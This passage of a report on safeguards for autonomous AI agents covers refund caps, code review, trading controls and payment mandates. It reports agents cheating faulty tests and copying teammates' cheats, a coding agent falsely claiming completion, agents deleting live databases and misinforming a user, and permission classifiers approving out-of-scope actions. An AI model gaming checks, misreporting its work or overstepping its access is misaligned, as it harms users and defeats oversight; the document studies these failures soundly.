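The formula assumes that p is known and is the same for every action, but a shop seldom knows p. To be 95% confident that its agent at least breaks even without a cap, the shop would need to see more than 3,700 refunds in a row without an error. A $100 cap raises the break-even error rate from 0.08% to 4%, so 74 correct refunds in a row would be enough. The cap therefore reduces both the loss from an error and how much the shop has to know about the agent.

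Both figures assume that errors are independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how badly that assumption can fail. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. In 17 experiments, Vaid gave 20,111 agents programming problems in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code tailored to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

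In the main model tested, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% cheated when they could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. Part of this effect came from the approval. Among agents who saw no cheat, 30 of 68 cheated when a single sentence told them that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

Catching a cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. In another experiment, copying fell only from 96% to 68% when a note said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. One likely reason is that even a rejected cheat gave other agents code that passed the faulty test.

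The formula assumes that an error causes no further harm once someone detects it and undoes its effects. In Vaid's experiments, a detected error could still cause others, so d·r overstates the value of monitoring for agents that share a record. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help, and recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

Vaid also placed one cheating agent in networks of 256, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule.

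Suppose wrong refunds spread the same way. With the $100 cap and monitoring, the shop would still gain $1.54 per refund at a 7% error rate, but it would lose $4.90 per refund at 30%. Testing each agent alone would miss the change. A limit on the group's total daily refunds would contain the damage, as would software that paused every agent when errors rose. Wrong refunds may not spread like this, because all of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

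### Reliability and values as a possible fourth condition

Some models copied the cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The agents all had the same rule and a similar record, so the difference came from the models. This is a reason to treat an agent's own reliability and values as a fourth condition.

Reliability is already in the formula as p, and a low enough p can replace the other safeguards. Values matter most in situations nobody planned for. A payment system can enforce a $100 cap, but it cannot stop an agent from exploiting a rule the shop wrote badly. If the agent reports the rule instead, it protects the shop from a mistake the shop hadn't noticed.

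A principal can set a cap or read a log directly, but can only infer an agent's values from its behaviour. Even if all 84 of an agent's 84 results are honest, its true cheating rate could be as high as about 3.5%. Results from one setting also may not carry over to another. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Good values also provide no compensation when an honest agent makes an expensive mistake.

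The agent's reliability and values are therefore part of the explanation, but a shop can rely on them only as far as it has evidence for them, and much of that evidence comes from work the shop limited and monitored. If the supplier replaces the model, the shop should keep the $100 cap and the monitoring until the new model has its own record.

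## Software engineering and customer service

Before AI agents existed, software teams had already developed most of the safeguards an agent needs, because human programmers make mistakes too. Programmers work on a copy of the code, known as a branch, and customers keep using the existing version until someone merges the branch into it. Automated tests run the changed program and compare its results with the expected ones, often within minutes. Version control, which records every change, lets the team return to any earlier state of the code. Colleagues review a change before merging it, and many companies release it to a small share of users first.

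These practices make it easy to limit an agent and to check and undo its work, which helps explain why software accounts for nearly half of the agent activity Anthropic sampled.

### One bug fix from request to release

Suppose the online shop's checkout charges some customers twice for delivery. A developer assigns the bug to Copilot cloud agent, a coding agent from GitHub, which hosts the shop's code. The steps before release in the table follow GitHub's documentation and Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*.

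| Step | What happens | Condition it meets |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A developer with permission to change the code assigns the bug, and the record of each change names that developer as co-author | Accountability |
| Repair | The agent writes to a single branch and cannot merge its own work | Constraint |
| Tests | A developer looks at the change and lets the shop's automated tests run on it | Monitoring |
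| Review | Someone other than the developer who assigned the bug approves the change and merges it | Monitoring and accountability |
| Release | The shop gives the new checkout to 5% of customers, watches for failed orders and restores the old version if it sees any | Constraint and monitoring |

The tests wait for a developer because the workflows that run them can access passwords and other secrets. GitHub advises developers to look especially carefully for changes to the workflow files. Administrators can turn off this wait. They can also let a Copilot review count towards the approvals a change needs, although that option is off by default.

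A staged release limits the damage from a bad change, but it can miss uncommon faults. If the shop takes 100 orders an hour, a two-hour trial with 5% of customers covers about ten orders. A change that broke every order would spoil those ten instead of 200, but a fault that affects one order in 100 would have only about a 10% chance of appearing.

Tests are also weaker evidence when the agent writes them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes 36 pieces of work by Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, under one set of written rules. The agent's own tests passed every time. In 11 cases, it reported the task complete although its code failed more than half of the experimenter's hidden tests. The agent had added a requirement nobody asked for. All the false reports came from Codex CLI under this one set of rules, and Claude Code made none in 18 claims of completion. A software team can reduce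 the problem by having someone other than the agent write the acceptance tests.

### What version control cannot restore

Version control can undo an agent's changes to code, but much of what an agent can damage lies outside the code. If an agent's change to a checkout system charges customers twice, restoring the old version stops the double charges but does not refund customers who have already paid twice.

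A production database, which holds a live service's records, needs its own backups, and even a good backup from last night lacks this morning's orders. Leaked credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, are worse, because the business can cancel them but can't take back what someone has already read with them. If the agent publishes a package, meaning code for other programmers to build into their own software, withdrawing it doesn't remove the copies already downloaded.

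Security flaws can pass tests and review because the program does everything its users expect until someone attacks it. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for about two years before researchers disclosed it in April 2014. Companies could install a corrected version quickly, but it could not protect any secrets that attackers had already taken.

### Two deleted databases

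In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform where users describe what they want and an AI agent writes the program. After nine days, the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company records.

According to SaaStr's own account, the main cause was that development and the live app shared a single database, so the agent could alter live records when it was only supposed to be building the program. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes anything, and had repeated the order eleven times in capital letters, but nothing in the platform enforced the freeze.

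Lemkin had no chance to stop the deletion. The agent that had caused the loss then wrongly told him that restoring an earlier version would not work, but he recovered the data by hand, according to Fortune (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a refund and an investigation, NDTV reported. Replit now gives each published app a production database separate from the one used in development. SaaStr considers this a real improvement but points out that it still does not enforce a code freeze.

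PocketOS, the car rental software company that lost its database in April 2026, had separated its live service from staging, a copy used for testing. Its agent was working in staging, according to the founder's account in PC Gamer. But the agent found a token that also worked outside staging, and it deleted the live data with a single command in nine seconds. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* quotes the founder as saying that PocketOS had created the token for routine work on web domains and did not know it could delete anything.

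Railway, the hosting company, confirms much of this on its blog. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the token carried the broadest of several access levels, and that the process for creating a token did not make the narrower options obvious. A person who deleted the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the agent used the API, which deleted the data immediately.

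The deletion also appeared to erase PocketOS's recent backups, and the latest one the company could find was three months old. Railway keeps separate disaster backups, and it recovered the database. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that both companies say the data is back. Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API.

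In both cases, the customer recovered the data by a method they had not known would work. A company should therefore practise restoring its live data before giving an agent access to it, and should keep the means of recovery somewhere the agent's credentials do not give access to.

### How coding tools sort actions

In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode, which uses a classifier, the default in Claude Code. By 12 November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). OpenAI and Cursor offer similar systems, both called Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's system, and *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes Cursor's.

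| Tool | Runs freely | Goes to a classifier | Needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Reading and searching files; editing files in the project | Most other commands, web requests and changes outside the project | Sending secrets outside the company; continuing after repeated refusals |
| Codex | Work inside the sandbox | Requests to act outside the sandbox | Cases where the agent finds no safer way after a refusal |
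| Cursor | Commands on an approved list or inside a sandbox | Actions whose risk depends on the context | Some of the actions the classifier blocks |

Most actions in the first column can do little harm or can be undone with version control. Anthropic lets its agent edit project files without a check because developers can review the edits later. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends any user-granted permission broad enough to run arbitrary programs, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the classifier.

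These systems leave very few decisions to people. In OpenAI's illustration from internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations include an interruption. Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions the classifier misses, so their figures are better evidence of convenience than of safety.

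OpenAI reports that its reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far while trying to help. It also refused 99.3% of attempts to hijack the agent through malicious text, or 90.2% when attacks that delete or tamper with data are included. Trębacz and colleagues explain that many of the missed cases were not serious enough to refuse. They also warn that the reviewer never sees what an agent does inside the sandbox.

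Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the company's classifier with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task and approved or refused the agent's commands. The researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline consistent with approval fatigue. But the testers were not working on their own projects, and people whose own data was at risk might read requests more carefully.

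All three companies sell these tools and benefit when customers let agents run for longer. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, found much higher error rates. The researchers gave deliberately vague requests to Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. When the agents proposed actions outside what the user was meant to have allowed, the classifiers approved 54% of them in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex.

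The two sets of results are compatible, because a command can look ordinary and still affect the wrong thing. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, and the agent chose some that belonged to a colleague. The user had not specified whose files to delete. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule against the action appeared nowhere in what the user had written or the agent had read.

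Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating its limits, for example that the agent could delete only the user's own files from one project. They resubmitted the same actions with and without this sentence. Adding it reduced wrong approvals from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the classifiers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the sentence included, none proposed a forbidden action. Switching to a stronger model did not reduce wrong approvals in Codex or Qwen Code. It did in Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to judge many of the requests, which the tool treats as a block.

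The sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were more complete than those a hurried developer would write. Some errors remained even after the limits were clear. In one run, Codex's classifier rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

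### Answers, refunds and account changes

A customer service agent can also make mistakes that look ordinary, but its work usually reaches the customer immediately. The severity of a mistake depends on what the agent was doing.

| Mistake | Can the company undo it? | Who is likely to notice? | Who bears the loss at first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a wrong answer | It can correct the answer, but not what the customer did because of it | The customer, perhaps weeks later | The customer |
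| Refuses a valid refund | Yes, by paying later | The customer | The customer |
| Pays an invalid refund | Only if the customer cooperates | The company, if it checks | The company |
| Changes the wrong account | It can restore the settings, but not recall a parcel sent to the wrong address | The account holder, when something goes wrong | The account holder |

Complaints are a poor substitute for tests in customer service. A customer who receives $60 by mistake has little reason to report it, and one who is wrongly refused $60 may decide not to spend an afternoon arguing. Some customers never learn that the answer was wrong. Jake Moffatt discovered the Air Canada chatbot's mistake only because the airline later refused his claim. A company that counts complaints will therefore underestimate its agent's errors, and will miss some kinds more than others.

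The figures that companies publish have a similar weakness. In February 2025, Salesforce, which sells customer service agents, reported that the agent on its own help site had handled 380,000 requests, resolved 84% of them and passed 2% to a person. The agent neither resolved nor passed on the other 14%, about 53,000 requests. Some of those customers may have found the answer elsewhere, and others may have given up. The 2% escalation rate could mean that the agent rarely needs help, or that customers have trouble reaching a person.

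Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. Repeat enquiries are a more informative measure than a resolution rate because they reveal some wrong answers that the rate would count as successes, although they miss customers who do not come back. The assistant dealt with refunds and returns as well as questions, but Klarna did not give separate figures for them or say how many decisions it later reversed.

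In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was hiring people for customer service again because focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept its AI assistant but wanted customers to always be able to reach a person. Klarna took more than a year to change its policy in response to the assistant's faults, whereas a failed software test can stop a change the same day.

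### The same agent in both jobs

Suppose one agent is equally good at both jobs and gets 2% of its work wrong. In 100 bug fixes, it makes two mistakes. If tests, review and a staged release each catch half of the mistakes that reach them, the number that reaches all customers is:

2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The agent also makes two mistakes in 100 refund claims, and both reach a customer because there is no similar series of checks. The software team has one-eighth as many harmful mistakes with the same agent. The real advantage is probably smaller, because a flaw that the tests miss may also be hard for a reviewer to see.

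Response time accounts for part of the difference. A bug fix can usually wait an hour for a reviewer, but a customer on the phone expects an answer within seconds. Only five of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues interviewed needed their agents to respond in real time, and these included teams building voice agents.

Software engineering and customer service also differ in who finds the mistake. A developer who sees a failed test has the skill to understand it, the authority to stop the release and a good reason to do so. A customer who receives a wrong answer often lacks the information to recognise the error, and can get it corrected only by persuading the company.

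A shop can use some of the software team's methods in customer service. It could run a new refund agent on 1,000 old claims before letting it handle real ones, start with 5% of customers, and hold each day's payments until the evening. But old claims are an imperfect test because they record what the clerks decided, not whether each item was really faulty. The shop would need to investigate a sample of them to find out how often the clerks were wrong.

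## Finance

Computer programs have traded shares for decades without a person approving each order. They follow fixed rules, such as selling 100,000 shares in small lots over an afternoon. Yet in the British regulators' survey, which DIGIT reported in October 2026, no more than 9% of firms used AI agents, or expected to use them within a year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

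The gap may come partly from what firms count as an agent, but some of the largest trading firms also treat AI differently. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying the Financial Times, says that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

### The rules for automated trading

A broker with market access can send orders directly to an exchange. Some American brokers used to let customers send orders under the broker's identity without the broker checking them first. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this practice with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, adopted in November 2010. The rule requires brokers to have controls that work automatically and before the trade. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, these controls must cover the broker's own trading as well as its customers'.

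The SEC requires these controls to block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds or that appear erroneous. Suppose a share trades at $50 and a customer has used $900,000 of a $1 million credit limit. The broker's system must reject an order for 3,000 shares at $50, because it would cost $150,000 and only $100,000 of credit remains. The system should also reject an order for 100 shares at $500, which fits within the credit limit but is priced at ten times the market price.

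The EU's main rules are MiFID II, a 2014 directive, and RTS 6, a detailed regulation. Both have applied since January 2018. Markets Media's *Market access rule the critical test for compliance* describes the directive's similar requirements for firms that give clients direct access to a trading venue.

| Condition | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Price and size | Block orders that appear erroneous | Block orders outside a set price range or above a maximum value or volume |
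| Credit | Block orders above pre-set credit or capital thresholds | Keep clients with direct access within pre-set trading and credit thresholds |
| Surveillance | Send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades | Monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
| Halt | No separate kill switch, but the controls can block new orders | A kill function that can cancel all of the firm's unexecuted orders |
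| Responsible party | The broker, whose chief executive certifies the controls every year | The trading firm, even if it bought the software from someone else |

The American rule, *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (Federal Register, 2010), requires risk controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. A customer therefore cannot raise its own credit limit, and the broker cannot blame the customer if the limit fails.

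A limit is of little use if it is too high or easy to bypass. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, has found that some set unreasonable capital thresholds and others excluded certain order types from their price checks. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* also recommends checking that temporary increases in a credit limit expire promptly, and training traders on when they may release an order that a "soft block" has paused.

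### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost about $460 million. The firm knew about the market access rule. Before the rule's credit checks became compulsory in November 2011, Knight's general counsel, Leonard Amoruso, told a conference that firms would have to make sure their procedures complied, according to Markets Media's *Market access rule stirs debate*.

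The SEC's 2013 order against Knight describes how the failure happened:

1. Knight installed new trading code on its servers but missed one of the eight.
2. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it.
3. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, the setting switched Power Peg on. The function split each order into smaller ones and sent them to the market.
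4. Power Peg should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order. But Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades in 2005, so the function kept sending orders.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

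The missing control was an automatic link between Knight's position limits and the system that sent its orders. The account where the trades accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop anything. Knight's main monitoring tool displayed positions only after the trades, sent no automatic alerts and relied on staff to notice a problem. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second:

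($3.5 billion + $3.15 billion) / (45 × 60 seconds) ≈ $2.5 million per second

At that rate, an enforced $2 million limit would have stopped the trading in about a second. With an alert after five seconds, as the EU now requires, the positions would already have reached about $12 million, and someone would still have had to respond.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error, but nobody acted on them. Once trading had gone wrong, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated Power Peg on those too. Knight needed a $400 million rescue within days, and the SEC later fined it $12 million in the agency's first case under the market access rule.

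Knight's software followed fixed rules and used no AI, yet it failed, so predictable code can still be unsafe. A limit on orders, which Knight lacked, would have worked even though nobody there understood what the software was doing. The same limit should stop a language model that sends too many orders, which makes firms' reluctance to let AI agents trade harder to explain.

### What changes with a language model

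Limits on price, size and credit do not stop an agent from making poor decisions within them. A firm has to test the agent to find such decisions in advance, and this is harder with a language model than with a fixed-rule program. The fixed-rule program will make the same trades every time the firm replays last year's prices through it, but a language model may respond differently to the same information, or change its answer because of an irrelevant difference in wording.

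Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000 attempts at the same case. The firm would need to run that case about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake. Keeping the model's version and settings the same can make its answers more repeatable, but the firm still has to test slight variations of the cases it thought of.

Variable answers are a particular problem in decisions about customers. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the FCA's board, Mills (2026) points out that a firm may have to show why it treated one customer differently from another. Mills also warns that a model can become less reliable as products, fraud patterns and customers' behaviour change, so testing it only before deployment is not enough.

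Many firms also depend on someone else's model. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that British firms classed as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier, according to DIGIT. Only 24% of firms said they understood these suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, 凤凰网 reports. In ordinary trading, FINRA has criticised some brokers for using suppliers' controls without understanding how they worked. The supplier of a language model may also change it after the firm has tested it.

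Several agents can cause harm together even if each stays within its limits. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton School simulation in which AI trading programs could end up manipulating prices without communicating, by responding to one another's trades. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee is concerned that agents could move deposits and investments so quickly that banks have little time to respond. The Bank is studying simulated markets with AI portfolio managers in a project called Logos.

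This danger predates AI agents. Fixed-rule trading programs contributed to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. But if many firms use the same few models, their agents may be more likely to make the same trade at the same time.

Customer decisions also lack an equivalent of the market price. A broker's system can compare an order's price with that of the latest trade and reject the order if the difference is too large. A bank has no such figure for checking an agent's decision on a loan to someone with an irregular income. The bank can cap the size of the loan, but a cap does not help an applicant whom the agent wrongly refuses.

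### Are firms waiting for the regulators?

Unclear supervision may also explain the caution. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms only on 24 November, after the survey. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an AI agent at all, and what liabilities that could create, so firms still had no clear answer.

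Uncertainty also affects decisions inside firms. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) reports that participants in meetings between regulators and firms named cautious risk departments and traditional methods of checking models as causes of delay. Participants also called for regulators to update what they expect firms to test. British MPs have accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach, a description the Bank of England's deputy governor rejects in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026).

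But firms have also told regulators that current frameworks do not prevent safe adoption, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). They asked for practical guidance and closer scrutiny of outside models. Mills received similar answers. Firms may be reluctant to criticise their supervisors, but they could have asked for different rules and mostly did not.

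Unsettled supervision is a weaker explanation for why JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater keep trading decisions away from AI. The American market access rule applies to an order whatever kind of software produced it, and brokers have worked under it for about 15 years. Doubts about the agents themselves probably matter more. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) finds that recent incidents have further shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. The benefit of using AI may also be small, because these firms already have trading programs that are faster and cheaper to run than a language model.

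Firms could be cautious about letting agents make payments and customer decisions because the rules are unclear, or because agents are unreliable or their work is hard to check. If unclear rules are the main obstacle, firms will probably start allowing more of these actions once the FCA has said who must pay for mistakes. If firms remain just as cautious, the second explanation is more likely.

### The manager who must answer

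Britain makes individual managers, as well as firms, answer for failures. The Senior Managers Regime began with banks in 2016, after the financial crisis, and later expanded to most firms regulated by the Financial Conduct Authority. Regulators must approve the people in the most senior roles, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities.

If a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the manager is not automatically at fault. Regulators can fine or ban the manager if they show that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) quotes an FCA official who said the regulator would use this regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving AI agents.

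Buying technology from a supplier does not remove this responsibility. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system run by a sister company, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised the supplier properly, including getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. A manager who relies mainly on an AI supplier's assurances could face a similar complaint.

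Suppose a bank's agent decides which customers can delay a loan payment, and after the supplier updates the model, the agent starts refusing people who qualify. The manager may never find out why the model refused a particular customer, but regulators can still ask whether the manager required notice of updates, repeated the bank's tests afterwards and checked a sample of refusals. This kind of accountability can therefore work even when nobody can fully explain the model.

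What counts as reasonable is less clear. A manager can compare a new payment system with others that banks have run for years, but banks have little experience with agents that act alone. A manager who could lose their career over a failure, and would gain little personally from success, has good reason to keep a person in charge of each decision. Accountability can therefore make firms more cautious than the expected losses justify.

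### The Mills Review

Sheldon Mills's review, published in July 2026, considers how AI could change retail finance by 2030. It adapts Feng and colleagues' five human roles, which range from operating the AI to only observing it. Mills expects the first three roles to fit existing rules fairly well. The rules become harder to apply when people only approve an agent's actions or observe the results, because they rely on people making decisions and named individuals answering for them.

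The review gives several reasons why accountability will become harder to trace:

- A model may change after the firm has approved it.
- A decision may depend on a chain of suppliers, each of which controls only part of the system.
- A person may have set an agent's limits months earlier without seeing the decision that caused harm.
- A customer's own agent may have supplied information or started the transaction.

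The last of these could affect firms that use no agents themselves. CIO Dive highlights the review's warning that firms will have to manage the terms on which outside systems can use their data and start actions. If a customer's agent misstates her income and the bank's agent approves a loan on that basis, an investigator needs records from both agents.

Mills does not propose replacing the Senior Managers Regime. No firm that contributed to the review asked for that, and Mills agrees that the regime still applies. The review recommends that the FCA monitor the move towards more autonomous systems and clarify how existing duties apply to them. It also makes six other recommendations:

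- review, within three to six months, whether general-purpose chatbots that influence financial decisions need more regulation
- coordinate with other authorities on risks that affect many firms at once
- expand the FCA's AI Lab, which helps firms develop and test AI
- build the foundations for agents to act in finance, including a trusted way to establish an agent's identity and authority
- use AI in the FCA's own supervision to find patterns that no single firm can see
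- develop a public-interest AI service that helps people manage their money

The recommendation on identity and authority has made the most public progress. In October, the FCA said it would develop a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

Consumers may want to delegate before firms are ready. Mills reports that one in five British adults is open to AI making financial decisions for them, especially about complex matters such as debt, pensions and investments. The FCA's *AI consumer research* surveyed 5,026 people through an online panel, whose members may be more comfortable with technology than other people. People who are open to the idea also might not give an agent access to their pension. But about 26% already trusted general-purpose tools such as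 ChatGPT for financial advice, and few realised that the usual routes to compensation would not apply.

Stan (2026) explains in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that an agent may come under financial regulation, and the company behind it may need a licence, once the agent starts moving money, arranging loans or making investment decisions. A company cannot avoid regulation by calling itself a technology provider.

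### How a payment mandate works

When a person pays online, the bank usually has evidence that the person approved that payment, such as a fingerprint or a code. An agent may pay hours after its user last looked at the screen, so this evidence may be missing. A payment mandate provides other evidence by recording in advance what the user authorised.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), first published in September 2025, is one design for payments made by agents. Suppose a customer tells her agent to buy a kettle for no more than £70 by Friday. Her phone signs these terms with a secret digital key, and others can use a matching public key to check the signature. If someone later changes £70 to £700, the check fails. AP2 calls signed records like this one mandates, and its first version used three kinds.

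| Mandate | What it records | Use in the kettle purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | What the user wants and the limits on the agent | The customer signs "a kettle, up to £70, by Friday" before leaving the agent to shop |
| Cart | The exact goods and price | The shop signs an offer of one kettle for £65; the customer also signs if she is present |
| Payment | That an agent took part, and whether the user was present | The card network and bank can see that the customer did not approve the final basket herself |

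A mandate is like the delegation token that South and colleagues propose, but it also links the customer's permission to a particular purchase. If she disputes the payment, the bank can compare the £65 kettle with the terms she signed. The shop can prove what it offered, and the agent's supplier cannot later claim that she allowed £90.

The record is only as precise as the instruction. If the customer wanted a full-size kettle and the agent bought a travel kettle, the purchase still fits her instruction, "a kettle, up to £70". The signature proves she accepted those words, but not that she understood what the agent might do with them. Mills warns that one-off consent may not be enough when an agent acts continuously, and expects mandates to be limited and revocable.

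### Who pays for the wrong kettle

Under British payment law, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next working day. The customer may have to bear up to £35 of the loss, or all of it if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Payments she did authorise get much less protection, so the outcome of a dispute depends heavily on what counts as authorisation.

| What happened | Was it authorised? | Who probably bears the loss |
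|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a forged mandate to buy a kettle | No | The bank, apart from any amount the customer must bear |
| The agent spends £90 despite the £70 limit | Arguably not, if the bank had agreed to apply the limit | The bank at first, which may try to recover the money from the agent's supplier |
| The agent buys a £65 travel kettle | Probably | The customer, unless she can return it |
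| The shop sends a broken kettle | Yes | The shop, under ordinary consumer law |

These outcomes are likely but not certain, because British courts have not settled how the rules apply to AI agents. They could differ if the customer had simply given the agent her card number. The bank would then have no signed limit to check, and might argue that she had authorised whatever the agent bought or had been careless with her card.

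Under American law, if a consumer gives another person her debit card, the bank can usually treat that person's payments as authorised until she tells the bank to stop. It is unclear whether an AI agent, or the company that runs it, counts as such a person. If either does, the consumer could bear the loss even when the agent exceeded her instructions.

When an agent makes an ordinary mistake, the right to return goods often matters more than payment law. British customers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery, so the travel kettle may cost its buyer only the return postage. But this right does not cover train tickets. In Mills's example, an agent checks its user's diary and books an evening train from London to Cardiff. If the agent misreads the diary, the user may have to rely on the railway's refund terms.

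A bank has little to gain from accepting an agent's payment and may have to refund it if something goes wrong. This may help explain why, as Business Quarter reports, some institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts. The Financial Policy Committee considers accountability, liability and compensation for agents' transactions unresolved. According to Albu, the FCA wants firms to work out how to recognise an agent, what its user has consented to, and how the customer can get help.

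Payment law mainly divides losses between the customer and the bank. Unless a contract or another law makes the agent's supplier pay, the supplier has less reason to design an agent that checks details such as size with the user before it buys. A supplier could voluntarily promise to refund purchases that clearly do not match the user's request.

Limits can reduce the number of disputes. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reports that the FCA has said agents need clear limits to protect consumers, and has given firms examples of good and poor practice. A price ceiling is the easiest limit to enforce, but whether the user can cancel the purchase also matters. An agent could buy a returnable £65 kettle by itself but ask before buying a non-refundable £40 train ticket.

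## Medicine and driverless vehicles

People use autonomous systems in medicine and driving even though mistakes there can cause irreversible harm, such as a stroke or a fatal crash. Since 2018, American clinics have used software that screens patients for an eye disease without a doctor reading the images. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026.

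Human doctors and drivers also make irreversible mistakes. Either a person or an AI has to renew the prescription or drive the passenger home, so the test for the AI is whether it makes serious mistakes less often than the person it replaces.

Medicine allows more time to intervene than driving does. A pharmacist can cancel a wrong prescription renewal until the patient collects the pills, and the harm may take weeks to develop. Medicine can therefore involve a person in every decision if patients accept some delay. A driverless car at 30 miles per hour covers 44 feet in a second, so nobody can approve each decision to brake.

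### Why a clinician usually decides

Checking whether a prescription should be renewed takes time and expertise, and the outcome of renewing it can be ambiguous. Suppose a patient asks for another 90 days of a blood-pressure drug. Pharmacy records show that she has collected it every month for two years, but not that her kidneys have weakened since her last blood test and that her usual dose may now be too strong. To find that out, a doctor needs a recent test and the training to interpret it. If she faints six weeks later, someone has to work out whether the cause was the drug, a new illness or a missed meal.

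The law generally allows only licensed clinicians to prescribe, and the licence also establishes who is accountable for the decision. A licensing board can question a doctor and suspend the licence, and an injured patient can sue for malpractice. A hospital can buy AI that advises its doctors without changing these arrangements, so AI that advises is much easier to adopt than AI that acts. But this can also put the doctor in a "moral crumple zone", where the doctor is held responsible for an AI error that was hard to see.

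### Utah's prescription renewals

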